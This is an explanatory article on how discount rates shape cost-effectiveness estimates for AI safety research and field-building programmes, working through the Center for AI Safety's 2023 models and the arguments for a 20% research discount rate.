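# Discount rates in cost-effectiveness models of research and field-building programmes

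## What does a discount rate do in a model of a research programme?

A discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Governments use discount rates to appraise railways and hospitals, and health economists use them to compare treatments that work quickly with ones that work slowly. Funders of research need one too, because the benefits of research programmes arrive late. A summer course for undergraduates may not lead to serious research until six or eight years later. To compare the course with a grant to a working scientist, someone has to decide how much a year of research done then is worth relative to a year done now.

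The choice of discount rate matters most for field-building programmes, such as courses, student groups, workshops, prizes and fellowships, which aim to increase or redirect the people working on a research subject. The best-documented attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of such programmes is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, commissioned in 2023. The models cover programmes in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. The Center's default rate was 20% a year, while the charity evaluator GiveWell was using 4% at the time. A benefit twenty years away keeps almost half its value at 4%, but only about one hundredth at 20%.

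### Benefit with the programme, benefit without it, and cost

Cost-effectiveness means counterfactual benefit per dollar. An analyst estimates how much research will happen if the programme runs, subtracts an estimate of how much would have happened anyway, and divides the difference by the programme's cost.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one of the posts presenting the Center's models, gives a toy example in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a professional research scientist and working from graduation, two years from now, until retirement, sixty years from now. A 2% chance of a 58-year career is 1.16 expected research years per student. Without the programme, the students would have the same careers but work on topics the Center considers of little relevance to safety, which count for zero in the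 model. The programme therefore gains 11.6 research years for $200,000, or 58 per million dollars.

The programme in this example changes what scientists work on but doesn't create any new ones. It gets credit for their entire careers because the model sets the value of the alternative to zero. If half the students would have gone into safety research anyway, the figure would drop to 29. Nobody observes what people would have done otherwise, so this part of any estimate is uncertain, and an error in it directly affects the result.

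The Center's full models include more factors. For each moment of a career, they multiply hours worked, the researcher's type and ability, the topic's relevance, productivity at that career stage, the probability that the person is still in the profession, and a time discount. They then add up the products over sixty years. The result is in quality-adjusted research years, a unit that scales everyone's work to that of an average research scientist. Because inexperience and dropping out have their own factors, the discount rate only compares years of research that are identical except for their date. Raising the rate because students often quit would therefore count dropping out twice.

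### The time weight

Suppose a scientist can start a year of safety research today, and a student will start one in six years, after finishing a degree and a doctorate. The two years of research are equal in skill, topic and hours, and neither would happen without a funder's help. With no discounting, they count the same, so the funder should pay for the cheaper one.

The research discount rate, r, is the fraction by which a year of research starting next year is worth less than an otherwise identical year starting now. If the same fraction comes off again for every further year of delay, research done t years from now has a time weight of

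(1 − r)^t

At a rate of 20%, the student's year has a weight of 0.8^6, or 0.26, so it would take 3.8 such years to match one of the scientist's. At 4%, the weight is 0.78 and it would take about 1.3. The rate can also be negative, which raises the weights above 1 and makes later research worth more.

| Research discount rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 8 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
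| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.058 | 0.0008 |

Over one year, the step from 20% to 30% looks like a modest disagreement. Over twenty years it changes the weight about fourteenfold.

The weights also limit how much a whole career can be worth. The sum 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … never exceeds 1/r. At 20%, a career that starts today is therefore worth at most five years of present research, however long it lasts, and the first ten years supply almost 90% of that. A career that starts in six years is worth at most about 1.3 years. At 4%, the limits are 25 and about 20 years. At a high rate, when people start matters much more than when they retire. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* points out that programmes with older students therefore look better at high rates, because those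 students start their research sooner.

The toy programme above had no time discount. With everything else unchanged, a 4% discount rate cuts its 58 research years per million dollars to about 20, and a 20% rate to 2.9.

The timing of what would have happened without the programme also matters. Suppose a fellowship recruits someone who would otherwise have joined the field two years later and retired on the same date. Without discounting, the fellowship adds two of the career's forty years, or 5%. At 20%, those two years make up 36% of the career's value because the earliest years carry the most weight. A high rate therefore favours programmes that only get people into the field sooner, which look almost worthless at a low rate.

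### Money, well-being and research labour

People discount several different things, and a good reason for discounting one of them may be no reason at all for another.

The case for discounting money is that it earns interest. At 3% a year, $52,033 invested today grows to $1 million in a century, so $1 million promised in a hundred years is worth $52,033 now. The Mercatus Center's *The Social Discount Rate*, a primer for policymakers, gives this figure and stresses that the reasoning doesn't apply to things nobody can put in an account. Research labour is one example, since no one can deposit a research year in 2026 and withdraw 1.03 research years in 2027. A funder can deposit the salary, so a programme's future costs do call for a money rate, but this makes little difference when the programme spends its budget within a year or so. The UK finance ministry's guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting*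 (2026), tells analysts to remove inflation from their figures before discounting, since adding the two rates together gives a wrong result.

Discounting well-being means treating a given amount of happiness or health as less important if it comes later. In *Discounting for climate change*, an early version of the survey *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes this from discounting consumption, the goods and services people use, and gives the two separate weights at each date. The weight on consumption can fall as people get richer even if the weight on well-being stays at 1, because richer people gain less well-being from an extra unit of consumption.

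*A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, by Kudymowa and Hu, shows that the right rate depends on the unit of benefit. GiveWell commissioned the review from the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023. On GiveWell's assumptions at the time, the rate is about 7% for a dollar of consumption, about 4% for a percentage rise in consumption and 2.3% for well-being itself. All three rates rest on the same forecasts and ethics, so a discount rate quoted without its unit is close to meaningless.

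A research year is an input, rather than money or well-being, and its value lies in what it eventually helps to bring about. That depends on the state of the field when the work is done: how many others are working on the problem, what tools and earlier results they have, and whether the answer will still be useful when it comes. Someone with no impatience can therefore hold a rate of 20% because they think the first few researchers shape a subject, while someone very impatient can hold a negative rate because they expect better instruments to let each researcher do far more in ten years' time. So a funder can't simply use the Treasury's discount rate for research.

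Modellers must also choose whether to put such considerations in the discount rate or in the estimate of benefits. Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report to the UK Treasury, that any adjustment to the rate has an equivalent adjustment to the size of the benefit. For example, the Treasury's February guidance used a rate of 1.5% for health effects and 3.5% for most others. An analyst who applied 3.5% to health but let its money value grow by 2% a year would get practically the same present value. Freeman and Groom want the government's rate to cover only timing and risk, with everything else in the estimate of benefits.

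The research discount rate combines the growth of the field, the quality of its tools and the risk that research comes too late into one number. This is convenient, but it forces the usefulness of research to change by the same percentage every year. An analyst who expects a field to be crowded for five years and then to become less crowded would do better to specify a researcher's usefulness separately for each year.

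### The usual reasons for discounting

HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 builds its 3.5% out of three general reasons. (The government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported in November, but the reasons are the standard ones.)

Impatience, or pure time preference, is the wish to have a benefit sooner for its own sake. HM Treasury puts it at 0.5% a year. Another 2% reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will do less for them. The remaining 1% is for the risk that some catastrophe or disruption, not otherwise allowed for in the appraisal, will prevent the benefit from arriving.

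Impatience applies to a research year only if delaying the research also delays the benefit, as it often does. If a vaccine needs ten more years of work, starting a year late makes patients wait a year longer, so whatever rate applies to their health also applies to the research. But if the research feeds into a safety standard that will take effect in 2035 regardless, work done in 2028 and work done in 2029 bring their benefits on the same day, and impatience is no reason to prefer either. Even where impatience applies, HM Treasury's plausible range for it is 0 to 1% a year, which is far too low to produce a research rate of 20%.

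The wealth argument mostly does not apply to research programmes. HM Treasury drops it for health because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, and the same exception covers research that saves lives. It does not cover research that makes people richer, at least where delaying the work delays the income. A similar argument applies to the number of researchers in a field, since each additional researcher may add less as the field grows. The relevant growth rate is then the field's, which can be well above 2% a year.

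Risk is a direct reason to discount later research. Suppose that each year there is a probability h that further research on the subject becomes pointless, because somebody solves the problem or the disaster it was meant to prevent happens. The chance that a research year t years away will still matter is (1 − h)^t, which is the time weight with h in place of r. With HM Treasury's 1% as h, the weight after twenty years is 0.82. Risk alone would justify a 20% rate only if a funder expected a one-in-five chance of such an event every year.

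### Three conventions for the same weight

Discount rates can also cause confusion because the same weights correspond to different rates under different formulas. Suppose research a year from now has a weight of 0.8. If the weight is written as (1 − r)^t, the rate is 20%. HM Treasury uses the compound-interest form, 1/(1 + r)^t, which makes the rate 25%, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. Under continuous discounting, where the weight is e^(−rt), the rate is 22.3%. All three give identical weights after any whole number of years. Greaves, who works in continuous time, remarks that the choice between continuous time and separate periods makes no substantive difference.

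A rate r in the (1 − r)^t convention is equivalent to a rate of r/(1 − r) in the compound-interest form and −ln(1 − r) in the continuous form. A rate of 4% becomes 4.2% and 4.1% respectively, a small change, but a rate of 30% becomes 42.9% and 35.7%.

Kudymowa and Hu found a mix-up between the two conventions in GiveWell's spreadsheet, where f stood for the weight after one year. The spreadsheet calculated the rate as 1 − f, but the surrounding formula required 1/f − 1. Correcting this moved one component of GiveWell's rate from 1.7% to 1.8%. The same mistake has a much larger effect at the rates proposed for research. Copying the Center's 20% into a spreadsheet built on 1/(1 + r)^t gives research eight years away a weight of 0.23 instead of 0.17, and overstates the weight of research twenty years away by a factor of more than two. Negative rates need the same care, because a weight of 1.2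 after one year is a rate of −20% under the first convention and −16.7% under the compound-interest one.

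## How did one set of models arrive at its estimates, and how much did discounting shrink them?

The Center for AI Safety published its models in July 2023, in a series of posts with public code. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, and Oliver Zhang gave high-level guidance. The inputs came from the Center's staff and from a survey of people who work on such programmes. The models cover seven programmes, some of them the Center's own. Four are for students:

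- the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and ten-day in-person programme for selected high school students;
- ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a summer course for undergraduates on the safety of machine learning, which the Center had already discontinued;
- a student group at a top university, a composite of several real ones;
- stipends for undergraduates who have a research opportunity in the field.

The other three were for working researchers and took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They were the Trojan Detection Challenge (a competition with prizes), a workshop and a social event.

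### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center measures all seven in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research (forty hours a week for fifty weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning research community. The scientist must work at peak productivity, do the work now and stay in the AI profession. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

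The modellers convert other work into this unit by asking how much of it they would trade for one standard hour. The multiplier, called "scientist-equivalence", is 10 for a professor's hour and 0.1 for an engineer's or a PhD student's. Topics have multipliers too. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and can trigger later, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Before any adjustment for productivity or timing, a professor's year on trojans is therefore worth 100 QARYs, and a PhD student's year on adversarial robustness is worth 0.1.

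The model includes only the value of technical research, so it leaves out any benefit from a programme leading a student into AI policy. This omission matters most for the Atlas Fellowship because its aims were broader than safety research.

For each participant, the modellers add up the following over sixty years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time weight × probability of still working in AI) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60

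The benefit is the difference between the totals with and without the programme.

When almost every factor is set to 1, the formula gives 58 QARYs per $1 million for the earlier toy undergraduate programme. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a similar toy programme for existing researchers. The programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, each of whom has a 1% chance of moving to adversarial robustness immediately and staying there for sixty years. That is 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

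### One scientist for one year

The Center compares its programmes with a simple benchmark, which shows the effect of the discount rate most clearly. In the benchmark, a funder pays $500,000 for a talented scientist to spend one year on trojans instead of on something with no relevance to safety. The modellers assume that this scientist has ten times the average ability and that trojans have ten times the standard relevance. Without discounting, the year would be worth 100 QARYs, but the published figure is 84.

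When readers asked about the gap, the modellers explained in the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* that the average time weight over the first year is a little less than 0.9 and that productivity is very slightly below its peak. The first figure is consistent with a 20% discount rate, at which the time weight is 0.8^t and averages 0.896 between t = 0 and t = 1. Productivity and everything else account for the remaining factor of about 0.94.

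The explanation also shows that the weight on research falls continuously through the year. If it dropped only once a year, the scientist's first year would count in full. Under continuous decline, even an endless career starting today is worth only 4.5 years of present research, slightly less than the five it would be worth with yearly steps. The weight after t years is (1 − r)^t, where r is the annual rate. This fits the Center's example, which equates one research year today with six research years eight years from now, since 1/0.8^8 is 5.96.

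In a second benchmark, a PhD student of the same exceptional ability receives $250,000 over five years, also for trojans research. The result is 8.7 QARYs, which is harder to explain. The time weights for five years add up to 3.0, and a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist, so the total before productivity is about 30. According to the modellers' reply, a student midway through the degree is about half as productive as at the peak of their career, which would reduce the total to 15. A result of 8.7 requires productivity and any remaining factors to average about 0.29. Some shortfall makes sense, because students are least productive in the early years, which have the highest time weights, but this does not obviously account for the whole gap. The modellers did call their arithmetic in the reply very rough.

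### From the toy examples to seven estimates

The modellers moved from toy programmes to the real ones by replacing the simple assumptions in four stages. They first put in each programme's budget and number of participants. They then added the probabilities that a participant pursues safety research seriously, gets into a top PhD programme and finds a research job, along with the scientist-equivalence of the jobs they might end up in. The third stage added ability and the relevance of people's research topics. The last added productivity, departures from AI and the discount rate at the same time.

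The table gives cost-effectiveness after each stage, in QARYs per $1 million.

| Programme | Budget | Participants | Careers | Ability and relevance | Productivity, attrition and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
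| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

The social is the simplest row to follow. About 300 people attended, and at the toy programme's 0.6 QARYs each they would produce 180. A large share of them were professors, who count tenfold, which brings the total to about 400. The modellers then assumed that the event permanently raised the relevance of attendees' research by about 0.05, compared with 0.01 in the toy programme, on the scale where adversarial robustness is 1. This raises the total about fivefold, to 2,100. The final stage cuts it to 150. The event cost $5,200, or roughly $35 per QARY.

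For students, the career stage is much more of a guess, because most of them have not yet started a PhD. The modellers count a PhD student as 0.1 scientist-equivalents during the degree and about 0.67 afterwards, an average over the chances of becoming a professor, a scientist or an engineer. Career prospects account for most of the stipends' rise from 560 to 2,600. Atlas gains the most from the next stage, almost ninefold, mainly because the modellers assume a change in what its participants go on to study. It still ranks last in the table because of its $9 million budget.

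### How much of the final fall comes from discounting?

The last stage reduces the estimates by a factor of about 70 for Atlas, 50 for MLSS and the undergraduate stipends, 20 for the student group, and 14 for each of the three professional programmes. The cost of one QARY rises from about $2,900 to about $210,000 for Atlas, and from $56 to about $2,900 for the stipends.

The Center's posts do not split this fall between productivity, attrition and discounting. A rough calculation, which is not the Center's, suggests that discounting does nearly all the work. Suppose that a programme leads to a constant stream of research from year d to year 60. Nobody leaves, and everybody is always at peak productivity. Without discounting, the stream is worth 60 − d years. At a 20% rate it is worth

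(0.8^d − 0.8^60) / 0.223

where 0.223 is −ln 0.8. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the factor by which discounting alone shrinks the estimate. The table includes the same calculation at GiveWell's 4% and at 30%, which the Center also considers plausible.

| Research starts | Shrinks at 4% | Shrinks at 20% | Shrinks at 30% | Fall in the Center's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.7-fold | 13-fold | 21-fold | 14-fold (professional programmes) |
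| In 2 years | 2.8-fold | 20-fold | 42-fold | 20-fold (student group) |
| In 6 years | 3.2-fold | 46-fold | 160-fold | 50-fold (MLSS, stipends) |
| In 8 years | 3.3-fold | 69-fold | 320-fold | 70-fold (Atlas) |

The match at 20% is close, though the start dates are only round guesses about when each kind of student begins serious research. A slightly more realistic version gives much the same answer for undergraduates. If they start a PhD in year 2 and finish in year 8, and their work is weighted at 0.1 during the degree and 0.67 after it, discounting shrinks the total 50-fold.

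Most of the fall comes from discounting the years of research themselves, rather than from the time students take to become researchers. Even if research starts today, discounting reduces sixty years of it to the equivalent of 4.5, a 13-fold fall. An eight-year delay before starting reduces the value by a further factor of about five. The student group's estimate falls less than those of the other student programmes because some of its members are already PhD students.

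The sixty-year horizon also inflates the figures before the last stage, because a mid-career scientist will not do research for another sixty years. If the horizon were thirty years, the undiscounted value of a career starting today would halve, but the value at a 20% rate would change by only about a tenth of 1%. One practical advantage of a high discount rate is therefore that the modellers need to know very little about what people will be doing in 2060. At 4%, a guess about someone's last decade of work would still affect the estimate.

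Attrition and productivity may still be important, but their apparent effect depends on whether discounting is applied first. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of researchers leave AI each year. Without discounting, this removes 42% of the research in a sixty-year career. After discounting at 20%, it removes only 8%, because most departures happen in years that hardly count. An analyst who switched to a low rate would therefore have to be far more careful about attrition. For the same reason, the approximate figures for 4% are too high. They put Atlas at about 100 QARYs per $1 million instead of 4.7, but a full model at 4% would give less than 100.

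The absolute estimates depend heavily on the 20% discount rate, however one divides up the fall. The Center argues for that rate on the grounds that research fields grow fast and early work in them matters most. That argument has to justify valuing Atlas at about a twentieth of what it would be worth at a 4% rate. The ratios between programmes change much less, although the stipends go from more than three times the Trojan Detection Challenge's figure to slightly below it.

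### Where the inputs came from

The modellers call their inputs "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". Most started as second-hand estimates made after brief thought. The modellers then adjusted them to be consistent with one another and to address disagreements between the Center's staff and outside practitioners. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to discuss the estimates for their programme. To compensate, the modellers leaned towards optimism when they were deeply unsure about outside programmes, so Atlas's low score doesn't come from deliberately harsh assumptions.

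Relevance is the most worrying input. To estimate it, the modellers asked practitioners which topics participants worked on before and after a programme, and multiplied the answers by the Center's view of how relevant each topic is. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, they assumed that contestants already spent half their research time on trojans (relevance 10) and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They also assumed that the contest moved 2% of later research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. In the model, all of the contest's benefit after it ends comes from this increase of 0.1.

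The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. In the student models, switching between two plausible views about relevance can change the final result a thousandfold. Changing the discount rate from 4% to 30% has a smaller effect, about a hundredfold for Atlas on the rough calculation above.

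Some readers found particular inputs hard to believe. One reran the code for the NeurIPS social and found that, in the model, the event raised the average relevance of attendees' research from about 0.21 to 0.26. The benefit came to around half a QARY per attendee. The Center's rough headcount of attendees included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The reader asked how a social could achieve so much.

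The half QARY follows from the assumptions. Multiplying a relevance gain of 0.05 by a discounted career of 4.5 years and by 2.2, the number of scientists a person counts as on average, gives about 0.5. The gain of 0.05 is the doubtful assumption, because nobody measured it. The same reader noticed that the code divided the total gain by 400 attendees, while the model's average attendance was about 312. If that was a mistake, it made the social look slightly worse than it should have.

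Another reader looked for the benchmark's exceptional scientist in the public parameter files and found every ability setting equal to 1. The modellers had confirmed in the comments that the benchmark's 84 QARYs include a tenfold ability multiplier, but the reader could not find it in the code. Without the multiplier, a year of a scientist's time would be worth 8.4 QARYs, or about 17 per $1 million, and even MLSS would slightly outperform the benchmark.

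Less contentious inputs made less difference to the estimates. The modellers varied labour costs, fixed costs, job prospects and the gap in value between scientists and other researchers. Among the student programmes, only changing the value assigned to PhD students moved an estimate by a factor of three or more, and the estimate it moved was the student group's. The social's estimate was more sensitive, because its budget was so small that higher labour costs could leave no money for attendees.

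### The code, and what happened after 2023

Anyone can rerun the models with other assumptions using the Center for AI Safety's code repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*. One set of files holds the inputs for each programme, and another holds the functions that all the programmes share. *Parameters*, the guide to the input files, explains that each scenario has two input lists, one for the world with the programme and one for the world without it. The second list starts as a copy of the first, and the modeller changes only what the programme affects. Each stage of the build-up similarly overwrites only a few simple assumptions.

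Many inputs are probability distributions instead of single numbers, and the published benefits are averages over those distributions. Definitions are in a separate spreadsheet, the Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, which has one tab each for contested concepts, inputs, and quantities that the code derives from the inputs.

The Center hoped that other organisations would extend the models, and released the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. There is little sign that the Center kept developing them. By March 2025 the repository had three commits (saved sets of changes) and no formal releases. A reader of the student post asked whether the Center had changed its spending because of the results or still relied on the approach, but neither is clear from the public record. The 2023 estimates are better read as a worked example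 than as current figures for the programmes they describe.

Holton, of the consultancy Arb Research, used QARYs to compare the Center's programmes with AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on research projects. Holton first assumed that each new researcher would produce ten discounted QARYs at a cost of $30,000, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter pointed out that at the Center's 20% discount rate, even an endless career of standard research is worth only five QARYs.

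Holton had not known about the 20% discount rate and recalculated the estimate using it. Ten years of work then counted as about 4.5, and Holton included only the half of participants who might become scientists, so the estimate dropped to 75. A three-year delay before people entered the field would halve it again, to about 38. Across these steps, discounting accounts for more than a fourfold reduction, and leaving out the engineers accounts for a further factor of two.

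## Why would a growing field make later research worth less?

The Center for AI Safety gives a one-paragraph argument for a 20% discount rate in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so a topic is far more neglected in its first years than later on. Good research makes more difference when few others are doing it, and early researchers can influence the work that follows. The Center contrasts a field of 3 researchers with one of 300. It also guesses that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, might now have 20% more researchers if it had started one year earlier. The Center thinks these effects are strong enough to make even a 30% rate plausible.

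Quantifying this argument requires knowing the field's growth rate and how quickly the value of an extra researcher falls as the field grows.

### From growth to a rate

Suppose a field has N researchers at time t and grows exponentially:

N(t) = N₀e^(gt)

Suppose also that the value of a year's work in the field rises with the logarithm of N. Every doubling then adds the same amount, so going from 3 researchers to 6 adds as much as going from 150 to 300. The slope of log N is 1/N, so an extra research year at time t is worth 1/N(t). This value falls at rate g, the same rate at which the field grows.

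If the field grows by a fraction G each year, a research year starting next year has a weight of 1/(1 + G). The research discount rate is therefore G/(1 + G). A 20% rate corresponds to 25% annual growth, and a 30% rate to 43%.

Returns may diminish more slowly or more quickly than the logarithm implies. If an extra research year is worth N^(−a), it loses value at rate a × g, and the yearly rate is

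r = 1 − (1 + G)^(−a)

Setting a = 1 gives the logarithmic case. If a = 0, the thousandth researcher adds as much as the first, so the field's growth is no reason to discount later research.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how such curves could arise. If a funder ranks available projects by value per dollar and funds the best first, a depends on how much more work qualifies as the minimum standard falls. If halving the standard doubles the amount of work that qualifies, a is 1. If it quadruples the amount, a is 0.5, because plenty of work is only slightly worse than the best. If it adds only about 60%, a is 1.5.

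| Exponent a | Total value | Rate at 10% growth | Rate at 25% growth | Rate at 50% growth | Growth needed for a 20% rate | Growth needed for a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises with the square root of N | 4.7% | 10.6% | 18.4% | 56% | 104% |
| 1 | Rises with the logarithm of N | 9.1% | 20% | 33.3% | 25% | 43% |
| 1.5 | Levels off towards a ceiling | 13.3% | 28.4% | 45.6% | 16% | 27% |

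So far, the value of adding a researcher has depended on how many people are working now. If past research has used up the easy problems, it may be more realistic to make that value depend on the accumulated stock of research instead. The formula stays the same in a field that has grown at rate g for a long time. Its stock of research is N(t)/g, which also grows at g, so the next piece of research again loses value at a × g. At 25% annual growth, half of all the research in such a field was done in about the last three years.

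The discount rate is higher in a field that has only just started, because its stock of research grows faster than its number of researchers. With logarithmic returns and 25% growth in researchers, the rate is 34% between the third and fourth years and 22% between the tenth and eleventh. This could partly justify a 30% rate, but only for very new topics.

### Two illustrations, two speeds

The discount rate in the Center's interpretability example should be 16.7%, slightly below the stated 20%. If a year's head start means 20% more researchers, the time weight after one year is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The rate would be 20% only under the compound-interest convention.

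The comparison between 3 and 300 researchers is harder to reconcile with the chosen discount rate. A field growing 20% a year takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, and mechanistic interpretability is much younger than that. Growing from 3 to 300 researchers in a decade would require 58% growth a year, which would imply a discount rate of 37% under logarithmic returns. If the growth took five years, the discount rate would be 60%. The two illustrations describe fields growing at different speeds, and the Center's 20% lies between the discount rates they imply.

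The growth also has to last. A field of three researchers that grew 25% a year would have about two million after sixty years, the horizon of the Center's models. The assumption is less implausible than that figure suggests, because a 20% discount rate puts almost all the weight on the first twenty years, and the field would have only about 260 researchers by then. But if growth stops after five years, this reason for discounting no longer applies after that point.

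A more serious difficulty is that the argument is about a single topic, while the models apply the discount rate to a person's whole career. Interpretability may be crowded in eight years, but a student who finishes a doctorate then could choose another topic, which may have only three researchers. If equally valuable topics keep opening up, later researchers will have the same chance to be early as today's, and the crowding of any one topic will be a poor guide to the value of their work. The Center would then need to show that safety research as a whole is becoming crowded.

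### From a whole field to one researcher

Starting interpretability a year earlier would shift the work of everyone in the field. The Center's models estimate the value of one person's research at one date, which is a much smaller change. They discount that research without modelling how the rest of the field responds.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, helps to explain how a field's growth affects the value of later research. The report considers research that must be finished before a risk arrives, and assumes logarithmic returns to the total work done by then. In one of its models, extra work doesn't affect how much other people do. In the other, growth feeds on itself, so anything that raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on.

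Suppose a field has 100 research years behind it and its total grows by 25% a year, reaching 931 at a deadline ten years away. If extra work doesn't change how much research other people do, one more research year makes the final total 932, whether it happens now or next year. The extra year is worth the same either way, so the discount rate is zero, however steeply returns diminish.

If a field grows in proportion to its size, an extra research year now adds 1% to a total of 100 and grows to 9.31 extra years by the deadline. An extra research year next year adds 0.8% to a total of 125 and grows to 7.45. The later year is worth 80% as much as the earlier one, which is the Center's rate.

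Diminishing returns don't affect the result of this second calculation. An extra research year is worth the same at the deadline whether it came from an early start or a late one, and an early start is worth more only because it has longer to compound. The rate is therefore g for every value of a. Applying this result to one marginal research year, instead of a field that starts a year earlier, requires assuming that a small addition to the field grows at the same rate as the rest of it.

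Cotton-Barratt regards both models as deliberate extremes and expects the truth to lie between them. If the field itself drives half of its growth and outside causes, such as AI being in the news, drive the rest, extra work compounds at half the field's growth rate. In the example above, that gives a discount rate of 10.6%.

Diminishing returns matter more where research pays off continuously, as in medicine. Cotton-Barratt proposes estimating the counterfactual value of such research from the extra progress the field will have made at each later date. If returns are logarithmic in the stock of research S, which grows at rate g, an extra research year at time t adds 1/S to progress at each later date, where S is the stock at that date. This contribution fades because other researchers would eventually have found the same things. The additions sum to 1/(g × S(t)), which falls at rate g. If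 the extra year instead adds 1/S^a, its value falls at rate a × g.

In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. An extra 3% of resources is then worth about 0.6 months of healthy life. Growth of 3% would justify a research discount rate of only 2.9%.

Neglect can matter even when research has a deadline. If ten teams race for the same result, nine of them waste much of their effort, so a year of work in an empty field is worth more than a year in a crowded one. Diminishing returns then apply to the number of people working at the same time, as in the original derivation. Applying a × g to research with a deadline requires this kind of crowding, since the exhaustion of easy problems is not enough to justify it.

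Safety research that must be ready before a particular technology arrives is closer to the deadline case than to medicine. A 20% discount rate for it depends mainly on early researchers bringing in later ones, or on researchers duplicating much of each other's work. The interpretability example assumes the first.

### How quickly do returns diminish?

Where the exponent does matter, the usual default is a = 1. Cotton-Barratt derives this from the difficulty of a field's problems. Suppose that difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems taking 10 to 100 hours as taking 100 to 1,000, and that harder problems are no more valuable on average. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in effort clears one more band and adds roughly the same benefit, so total benefit grows logarithmically with effort.

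The result holds less well if researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt tested this case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return on further work fell by a factor of 4, compared with 5 under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2. If the return is modelled as falling with a power of total effort, the exponents are about 0.86 and 0.49. With 200 problems, the return fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the logarithmic case. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the discrepancy is mostly an artefact, because new questions tend to emerge as real fields develop.

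There is also some historical support. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science makes first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while its resources grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt sees a similar pattern in US approvals of new drugs, but acknowledges that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain it.

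The theory's weak point is that it gets diminishing returns by assuming that projects differ enormously in difficulty or promise. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that such a model to a large extent "assumes the conclusion". The same post notes that if lines of inquiry vary this much in promise, progress may approach a ceiling, which is worse than logarithmic. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting point for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure. Some problems have a different structure. The post's example is a pile of rubbish in a garden, where the last truckload costs about as much to remove as the first.

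*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. Logarithmic returns fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square-root law fitted better. This is a problem for the Center's argument, which is about the early phase. With a square-root law's exponent of 0.5, a field growing at 25% would justify a rate of 10.6%. The evidence is thin, however, because the relationship fluctuated a good deal over time and it isn't clear that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

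Some measures show no diminishing returns. Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns in mathematics when counting new formulas, theorems and axioms. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared hundreds of subfields of physics and mathematics, and over a hundred of economics, using more than 1.3 million papers. The number of papers scaled with the number of distinct authors to the power 1.04 in physics, 1.07 in mathematics and 1.01 in economics, so larger subfields had slightly more papers per author. With the mathematics exponent, 25% growth would imply a discount rate of about −1.7%.

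That figure is unsuitable as a discount rate because Dong and colleagues compare different subfields, most of them well established, rather than following any one of them as it adds researchers. When they count an author once for every paper, the exponents fall to between 0.88 and 0.96, so even the direction of the result depends on the counting method. Most importantly, the thousandth paper on a topic may be worth much less than the tenth. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, studied six new fields and found that papers per new author rose with the number of entrants in some and fell in others.

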